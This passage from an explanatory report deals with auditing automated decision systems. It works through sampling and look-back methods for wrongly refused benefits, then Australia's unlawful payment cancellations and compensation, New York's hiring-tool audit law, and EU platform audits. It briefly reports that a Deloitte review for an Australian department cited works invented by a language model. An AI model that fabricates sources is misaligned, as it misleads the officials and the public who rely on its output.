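An auditor can easily mistake the cause, because a wrongly refused case may contain an old tax file that didn't cause the refusal. The auditor can check by re-running the 45 cases with the correct income and everything else unchanged. Any case that is still refused had another fault as well.

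A finding can stay open for years if it has no deadline. In 2022 the Australian parliament required the head of the employment department (DEWR) to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for job seekers who use its online services, but set no deadline. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the framework still didn't exist and recommended that the department act "as soon as practicable". DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026.

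### One faulty file or a faulty class

If an official at the invented agency typed an income of £1,510 instead of £1,150, the agency can correct that file and perhaps check the official's other cases from the same week. The tax-file fault affects a whole class of decisions, because the software would have treated anyone with old data the same way.

The other 15 wrong refusals in the sample had assorted causes, such as typing mistakes and misread letters. Each represents 30 refusals, so the auditor expects about 450 such errors in the year (very roughly 250 to 730). But they share no feature that a search of the records could find.

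The decision records include the date of each input, so the agency can look for stale-data errors by searching for every automatic refusal on income grounds that used a file over three months old. Suppose the search finds 2,000. About 67 of the 500 sampled refusals should match the same search, and 45 of those, or 67%, were wrong. At that rate, the 2,000 refusals again include about 1,350 errors. The interval narrows to roughly 1,120 to 1,570, because the agency now has a count of the matching refusals instead of an estimate. The remaining 650 or so were probably correct despite the old data, for example because the applicant's income hadn't changed.

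Before relying on the search, the auditor should check that it returns all 45 known errors. If it returned only 38, the agency would have to widen it.

The look-back may also have to extend beyond the audit period. If the governance log shows that the software began accepting old tax files two years earlier, the look-back should include those two years, along with staff decisions and payment amounts that relied on the same files. Old files can also understate income, so they may have caused some of the year's wrong approvals. Whether the agency should recover money it paid out through its own mistake is a separate question that shouldn't delay the refunds.

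A look-back should end on the day the fault stopped. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's income support payments after the head of DEWR had decided to pause certain cancellations. A look-back that ended on the date of that decision would have missed these people.

### How many refusals to review

The agency could review the 2,000 marked refusals, review all 15,000, or write to everyone it refused and review the cases of those who reply. Writing to people helps only if they answer, and Australian experience suggests few will. DEWR contacted people whose payments it had cancelled unlawfully but whom it hadn't decided to compensate. By December 2025, 54 of about 313 had sent further information, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

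The table assumes that 20% of wrongly refused applicants and 10% of the others reply, and that reviewers catch every error in the files they open.

| Approach | Files reviewed | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals left | Files per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the 2,000 marked refusals | 2,000 | 1,350 | 450 | 1.5 |
| Review all 15,000 | 15,000 | 1,800 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Write to all 15,000 | 1,680 | 360 | 1,440 | 4.7 |
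| Review the 2,000 and write to the other 13,000 | 3,345 | 1,440 | 360 | 2.3 |

Letters alone are a poor choice, since they leave most of the work to people who may have moved, fallen ill or given up. Reviewing every file finds the most errors, but after the first 2,000 files, each correction takes about 29 hours of reviewers' time. The combined approach seems best for this agency. Replies to the letters can also include evidence that was never in the file, which internal review would not find.

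A full review is easier to justify when most decisions in the class are wrong. Michigan's agency reversed 70% of the fraud findings it reviewed and refunded over $20.8 million.

### Putting the decisions right

The agency should first stop making the same mistake. It can do this without shutting down the whole system by sending claims with old income data to staff. There are about 170 of these claims a month, or 2,000 a year. Those applicants will wait longer, so the agency may need extra staff or interim payments.

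The agency should then reopen the marked cases without waiting for the applicants to ask. It made the mistake and has the records, while most of the applicants don't know that anything went wrong. If it refused someone £300 a month in March and corrects the decision in November, it owes eight months' benefit, or £2,400. The person may also have paid late fees or borrowed to cover the rent, and should be able to claim for those costs in the same process.

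Many appeal deadlines will have passed. The agency should waive them for every case in the look-back, since applicants couldn't have appealed against a fault they hadn't been told about. If the law doesn't allow the agency to reopen old decisions, it can use a separate compensation scheme, as DEWR did.

A letter about a reopened case has to make sense to someone who last thought about it three years ago. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised DEWR for not telling people in its first letter when or why it had cancelled their payment. The letter announcing compensation left out the amount, which the payments agency sent separately. Without the amount and the calculation behind it, people couldn't judge whether the sum was right or whether to claim more.

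The agency won't be able to reach some people at their old address. It can look for newer details in other public records, ask advice centres to spread the word, and keep the money available for late claims. It should report these people as "not found", because counting them as "no response" would make the look-back appear complete. If someone has died, the agency should find out whether the estate can claim.

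The total paid is a poor measure of a remedy. The Dutch government's €61 million for students, for example, doesn't show how many received the right amount. The Public Service Ombudsman's *Compensation schemes are vital when the state fails*, written with the UK's National Audit Office, warns that a badly handled scheme can make the original failure worse.

### Changing the system

The invented agency's most direct repair is to have the software reject any income figure over three months old and ask the applicant for payslips. Lowering the score threshold would also reduce wrong refusals, but the agency would then approve some ineligible people and still rely on old figures. Lowering it makes sense only if errors cluster just below the cut-off, and the agency should first test the change on the audited sample to see how many correct refusals would become wrong approvals.

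If the agency trains a new model on past decisions, it has to correct the about 1,350 wrong refusals first, or the model will learn the same mistake. Correcting only the marked cases still leaves about 450 errors, which is another reason not to assume past decisions were correct.

Staff also need permission to replace an outdated figure and overrule the refusal it caused. If a vendor supplies the tax data, the contract should require the vendor to date every record, announce changes to the feed and keep old software versions for re-runs. The agency should enter each change in the governance log with the number of the finding that led to it, so that the next auditor can match them.

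The next audit should come before the usual date. A small one three months after the repair would catch a failed fix before it affected another year's applicants.

### Closing a finding

When the head of operations reports that the repair is finished, the auditor should mark the finding as "implemented" but leave it open. To close it, the auditor needs to check a new random sample of refusals made since the repair. Re-checking the original 45 would not show whether the repair worked, because the agency knows which cases they are and has already corrected them.

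Suppose the auditor draws 300 new refusals and finds none that relied on stale income. The error rate is then below about 1%, with 95% confidence, compared with 9% before. The auditor can also repeat the search of the decision records, which covers every case but relies on the recorded date of each file. If a programmer had merely changed the date on every old tax file to the day the software imported it, the search would find nothing and people would still be losing their benefit. Reviewers who compare the income with payslips would notice that it was out of date.

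Two more samples are worth drawing. One is of the reopened cases, to check against bank records that the money arrived. The other is of the claims that staff now decide because the income data are old. Staff had an error rate of 8% in the original audit, so moving cases to them could replace one kind of mistake with another.

### Australia's first look-back

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is the set of rules and software that penalises job seekers who miss compulsory tasks. From April 2022 it cancelled payments without the case-by-case judgement that the amended law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the cause to DEWR, where the policy team assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, had asked about the change from "must" to "may"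 in April 2021 and said a discussion was "critically important". DEWR replied that the bill wasn't meant to change any processes.

Later checks couldn't easily have caught the fault. Services Australia's quality system checked for decisions without a legal basis, but both agencies believed the automatic cancellations had one.

DEWR stopped the cancellations in July 2024 but didn't announce this until 26 February 2025. Earlier that month, Services Australia was still warning people that their payments might be cancelled if they missed another task. In June 2025, DEWR began contacting the 964 people affected. Their payments had been cancelled 985 times, each time leaving them without income support for at least four weeks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that 46% were First Nations people, compared with an average of 16% of those using the employment service. Almost a quarter had a recorded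 vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

Staff reviewed every cancellation, as DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* explains. If the original decision had ignored relevant information in the records, DEWR repaid the person without requiring an application. If the records contained too little information, or the cancellation looked appropriate, DEWR invited the person to send more. By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,964.

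That is about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of the basic payment. Most people therefore seem to have got back little more than the income they had lost. Anyone who had also paid penalties or borrowed money had to make a separate claim.

DEWR excluded the others because a lawful decision might also have ended in cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach unfair and unreasonable. People had lost their income unlawfully and had to find old evidence up to three years later to correct the department's error. DEWR's position has some logic, since compensation normally covers only a loss that the mistake caused. But applying it required an expensive case-by-case review. DEWR could have skipped much of that review by paying the remaining 313 people, which would have cost about A$450,000 at the same average.

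### The errors in the commissioned review

In December 2024 DEWR hired Deloitte to examine the framework's software under a A$439,000 contract. The review found serious faults, but in August 2025 it emerged that the report cited works that didn't exist. Christopher Rudge, an academic, identified them as inventions of a language model. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, forwarded a journalist's enquiry about the errors to Deloitte and asked for a response by the end of that day.

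Deloitte admitted using generative AI, and DEWR confirmed that the firm would repay the last instalment of its fee, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). DEWR published a corrected version of the report on 3 October 2025, and the page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another in February 2026.

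Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) says that the corrections didn't affect its findings. That may well be true of the main findings. The Ombudsman had used the statute and the agencies' records to establish that the cancellations were unlawful, and DEWR had found another software fault before Deloitte started. But readers of the original report couldn't tell which of its other claims had real support.

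An agency can check an audit report by sampling too. If one in ten of the report's references is false, looking up 20 at random gives an 88% chance of finding at least one false reference. For findings about individual decisions, the agency should ask for the case numbers and read some of the files.

### The second look-back and the restart

The other software fault affected many more people. Someone whose payment is on hold has four weeks after notification to meet a "reconnection requirement", such as contacting an employment adviser, before DEWR can cancel the payment. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* dates the fault to a change in December 2020. The software calculated the four weeks from the wrong dates and generally cancelled payments too early. DEWR noticed the fault in September 2024 while changing the system, and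 paused these cancellations.

The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, reports over 80,000 cancellations under these rules in a single year before the pause. Some of these may have been valid, since some people would also have missed the correct deadline.

DEWR has changed its approach to compensation for this larger group in ways that address several of the Ombudsman's criticisms. In its *Principles of compensation*, DEWR promises letters that explain what the cancellation was for and when it happened, and lets people claim for all their losses at once. If staff doubt whether someone qualifies, they are to send an invitation anyway. For lost income support, a written statement will usually be enough evidence, according to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance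 Framework*.

The new scheme is worse than the old one in one respect, though, because nobody gets money without applying. DEWR began emailing invitations in batches in October 2026, and anyone who ignores or never sees the email will probably get nothing. DEWR's records should show whose payment stopped too early, so it could have repaid those people for at least the days between the actual cancellation and the earliest lawful one. DEWR can argue that its records don't show who would have reconnected if given the full four weeks, but it didn't need to know that to make this minimum repayment.

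DEWR corrected the dates, rewrote the notices and resumed these cancellations on 26 October 2026. Duggan, the department's head, had said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that they would restart only once he was satisfied the software and decisions would comply with the law. He made this depend on further testing, but the judgement was still the operator's own. The Antipoverty Centre and other groups on DEWR's advisory panel objected that the department hadn't adequately shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions. An outside auditor could test both positions by checking a random sample of the cancellations made since the restart.

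Cancellations for repeatedly missing tasks, the kind that affected the original 964 people, remain paused. The Point (2026) reports that the government has set aside A$44 million for repairs to the framework, largely to pay for human decision-makers. Duggan expects these cancellations to resume in the first quarter of 2027.

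## How required periodic audits have worked in practice

Australia began reviewing its cancelled payments because lawyers and staff happened to notice a fault. Laws that require periodic audits are meant to make such discoveries depend less on luck. They work only if organisations commission the audits, auditors find what is wrong, and someone acts on the results. New York City's hiring law has applied since July 2023, the first audits of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA) came out in late 2024, and public audit offices have been examining government algorithms for several years.

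### How many New York employers posted an audit

Local Law 144 requires employers to notify applicants about a hiring tool and post a summary of its bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched for these notices and summaries in the autumn of 2023. The students checked the websites and job-site profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and researchers then verified their findings.

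| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law's requirements.

The sample probably makes publication look more common than it was. The researchers listed mostly employers that had hired Cornell graduates, but they also added employers identified in a pilot search that summer, which had found audits from 14 employers. They randomly drew the final 391 employers from a list of 511, so the sample should include about 11 of those 14, which could account for more than half of the 18 audits.

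However, the students missed some documents. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers at the researchers' request, and two of the 26 that replied supplied audits the students hadn't found. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The table doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. The 14 audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 employers with New York jobs used a covered tool, but 7% if 200 did.

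The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another employer in the study posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

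### Audits that employers kept to themselves

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below the four-fifths level of 0.8. That leaves almost 98% at or above it, although the paper gives 96%. In a companion study, people in the audit industry told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit.

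Selective publication could explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and half of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If 80% of employers without a low ratio publish their audits and only 20% of those with one do, the public will see 50 audits, of which 10 contain a low ratio. The share with a low ratio will appear to be 20% instead of 50%. The interviews are hearsay about unnamed clients, so they don't establish how often this happens. But the researchers found one employer that had taken down its audit before their study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't answer when the researchers asked.

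The law gives employers a reason to hide bad results. It doesn't prohibit low ratios, but other laws prohibit discrimination, and an applicant or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could use a published audit as evidence. An employer that doesn't publish risks a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year. *Null Compliance* argues that a lawsuit can cost far more. The argument is convincing even though one of the cases it cites, an age discrimination settlement with the tutoring company iTutorGroup, cost $365,000, less than the maximum fine for a year. Employers that expect never to be fined aren't deterred by the maximum fine.

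### The Comptroller's check on the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mainly waited for complaints and received very few.

One reason may be that complaints did not reach the department. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the audit, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached it. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was advised to complain to the employer instead. Applicants also rarely know that a tool has screened them, so few would have had a reason to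 call.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper puts the number at "at least 17". The figure counts potential violations rather than companies, so a few companies could account for several each. A full investigation might not confirm every violation.

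All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group. The comparison therefore shows how well the department read audits that employers had chosen to post, but not how many employers failed to post one when they should have. This makes the result worse for the department, because published audits were the easiest to check.

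The department had a workbook for investigations and could get technical help from the city's technology office, but it made little use of either. It also didn't track when employers' yearly audits were due. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allowed the department to investigate on its own initiative, but that it rarely did. *Null Compliance* had assumed that the department lacked this power.

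The department responded that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, a central record of complaints, better reviews of bias audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's 17 potential violations.

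Those refusals leave the largest gap open. Employers that hide their audits will rarely attract complaints, so handling complaints better won't expose them. The department also can't reasonably rely on a lack of evidence if it won't look for any.

### Enforcement in 2026

After the audit, lawyers told employers to expect tougher enforcement. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) warned in August that employers shouldn't mistake a quiet period for low risk. Such predictions come from firms that sell help with compliance, so they are worth comparing with what the department did.

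The New York City agency that enforces Local Law 144 became more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450 and to create a research division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September the city announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, but that case and a lawsuit against another delivery company, Motoclick, were about delivery workers' pay. The briefing's passage on Local Law 144 explains the duty but cites no case under it.

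The DoorDash settlement requires the company to set up a system through which workers can send details of their trips directly to the department. A similar system would suit hiring audits. If job applicants could report their applications and rejections this way, the city would have some evidence that didn't come from employers.

In May, a council member proposed an AI oversight office within the department to receive complaints, Hoodline (2026) reported. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, has emphasized enforcing existing laws. For Local Law 144, the obvious first step would be to resolve the 17 potential violations.

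### The first platform audits

The DSA avoids New York's coverage problem. The European Commission publishes a list of the covered services, those with over 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a missing audit is plainly a breach. The difficulty has been the quality of the audits.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors checked three kinds of duty in the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in the last quarter of 2024. Platforms had to explain their recommendation systems and give users control over them, avoid showing minors advertisements based on profiling, and avoid using sensitive personal data to target advertisements. The auditors applied the same law in noticeably different ways, and their work often lacked technical depth.

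The reports followed ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work other than audits of financial accounts. It lists five ways to gather evidence:

- inspecting documents, settings or samples of code
- watching staff carry out a procedure
- interviewing people who know the system
- getting confirmation from a third party
- carrying out a procedure again independently

Solarova and colleagues object that these techniques suit systems that stay much the same, such as a ledger, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow. A recommendation system responds differently to each user and keeps changing. The objection is fair, but the list is only part of the problem. The standard allows an auditor to use the first and last techniques to draw a random sample of account suspensions from the whole year and decide each one again, but it doesn't require good retrospective work of this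 kind.

A check of documents can miss false explanations. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only confirmed that videos came with explanations would have missed that these were false.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create artificial users, have them behave in set ways and record what the platform shows them. Their worked example is the ban on profiling minors for advertising. This method would have caught the false explanations. However, small choices such as how long a session lasts can change the result, so two honest auditors might disagree. The method also tests the platform only as it is on the day of the audit, so it can't show whether the platform wrongly suspended a real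 person's account eight months earlier.

The law requires audit evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but leaves auditors to decide what that means in practice. Its benchmarks are just as loose. Platforms must describe the "most significant" criteria behind their recommendations in "plain and intelligible language", but the law defines neither phrase, so platforms and auditors have worked out their own meanings. Differences between two platforms' reports may therefore reflect different definitions. Solarova and colleagues recognise that very detailed rules could become rigid and soon go out of date. That is a good reason to leave the choice of method open, but not to have each auditor define plain language separately.

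Sampling also varied, and some audit firms relied heavily on data the platforms reported about themselves. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, point out that the rules require auditors to justify the size and method of their samples. They also distinguish posts sampled before moderation from posts sampled afterwards. The second kind of sample leaves out everything the platform has already removed. An auditor could use it to estimate how much illegal content remains visible, but would need a list of removals to find posts taken down by mistake.

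### Negative opinions and Commission action

The overall opinion in a DSA report is a poor guide to how well a platform complies, because one failed obligation makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with 40 obligations and an independent 95% chance of meeting each has only a 13% chance of avoiding a negative opinion (0.95⁴⁰). A platform with one minor failure gets the same overall opinion as one with 20 serious failures, so counting the conclusions on individual obligations gives a better picture of compliance. Obligations on which the auditor couldn't reach a conclusion should be counted separately, since a platform that withholds evidence could otherwise look better than one that provides it.

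Sekwenz and colleagues explain that after a negative finding, the European procedure formally requires the platform to correct the deficiency, describe what it did in an implementation report and submit to another evaluation. New York's law has no equivalent step. The European procedure at least gives the next year's auditor a list of commitments to check.

The audits are harder to connect with enforcement. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, about a year before the first audit reports appeared, so the audits can't have prompted that case. It has since opened others, including one against TikTok over election risks and one against the shopping platform Temu over illegal products. Even when a case follows an audit, the audit may not have contributed to it, because the Commission also has complaints, press reports and its own requests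 for information. A Commission decision that relied on an auditor's finding would be better evidence of a connection.

### What public audit offices have found

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Nine selected algorithms are not a basis for estimating a failure rate for the whole government, but the result shows that an auditor with its own criteria can fail most of the systems it examines.

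The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's use of AI and later checked whether the city had followed the recommendations. The first audit, published in 2023, covered January 2019 to November 2022 and looked at a sample of agencies, including the police and the child welfare service. It described the city's approach as "incomplete and ad hoc". According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly implemented the recommendations. The city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and started assessing risks. It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

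The lack of a complete inventory limits every later audit, because nobody can sample decisions from a system that isn't listed. Agencies report their own tools, and some of the risk assessments are voluntary. The city responded that its latest yearly report listed a record number of tools. That is progress, but the list may still be incomplete. An auditor could check it against software contracts and vendor payments, just as one can check a decision log against the letters sent.

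A law passed in 2025 requires the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to examine agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. City & State reported later in the summer of 2026 that the budget had six posts for it, but the city had announced nothing further about the office's work.

These audits looked mainly at how agencies manage their systems. By contrast, the UK National Audit Office's investigation of Child Benefit and the Australian Ombudsman's reports on cancelled payments established what had happened to particular groups of people and how large those groups were. Both followed signs of trouble and were not part of a fixed cycle. A known problem makes it much easier to choose which files to examine, so scheduled audits probably need to review some cases at random to find problems that nobody has noticed yet.

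### Do weak audits make matters worse?

Critics of required audits share the German Marshall Fund's worry about "audit-washing" and argue that a weak audit can be worse than none. They usually complain that the tests are too narrow, that clients pay the auditors, and that operators decide whether the audit requirement applies to them. The three regimes differ on each of these points.

| | New York hiring audits | EU platform audits | Public audit offices |
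|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether an audit is due | The employer | The Commission, by listing the service | The audit office |
| Who pays the auditor | The employer | The platform | The public |
| What the auditor measures against | Set ratios with no pass mark | Legal duties, some with undefined terms | Usually the office's own criteria |
| What follows a bad result | Nothing under this law | Corrections, a report on them and another evaluation | Recommendations, and sometimes a follow-up |

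New York fits the critics' description best, since all three complaints apply there. But its audits can't reassure most applicants, who will never see one. The Cornell students looked through an average of 19 pages per employer and often failed to find an audit. When they thought they had found one, they were right only 31% of the time. None of the published reports contained enough information to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

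The audits seem to have falsely reassured the department enforcing the law more than they did the public. The department read 32 published audits, found one problem and concluded that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Without the law, it would have had no audits to misread and no grounds for confidence.

Companies pay their own auditors in New York and under the DSA, which is a problem, although the evidence of how this affects algorithm audits is mostly indirect. *Null Compliance* cites an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some readings rechecked, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories reduced their pollution. There is little reason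 to expect hiring audits to be immune, because an auditor can quietly adjust a selection rate more easily than a smokestack reading by changing which applicants count.

Defenders of these laws reply that even poor audits create records that others can use, and New York supplies good evidence for this. Because employers had to post their audits, researchers could collect them, and the Comptroller's staff could use the researchers' lists to test the department's work, which led the department to promise better reviews. *Null Compliance* also argues that the law makes employers measure outcomes and ask whether they need the tools at all. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. That is a real change, but it doesn't show that hiring became fairer, since the people who replaced the software may be just as biased.

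The case for required audits is weaker on remedies. Employers can comply fully with Local Law 144 without reconsidering any rejected applicant, and the 17 potential violations the Comptroller identified concern the audits, not individual applicants. The DSA's implementation reports are better, but they describe changes to the platform, which need not correct past decisions about individual users.

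On balance, the New York record supports repairing the audit requirement rather than abolishing it. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the results, and collecting all the audits in one public register. With those two changes, a missing audit would usually be a violation that anyone could spot. Assigning auditors from a common pool, as in the Indian experiment, would deal with the payment problem.

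Cunningham and Witt report that Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits. It also lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This gives employers a reason to test, which New York's law does not, but they can run several tests and show the court only the best one.
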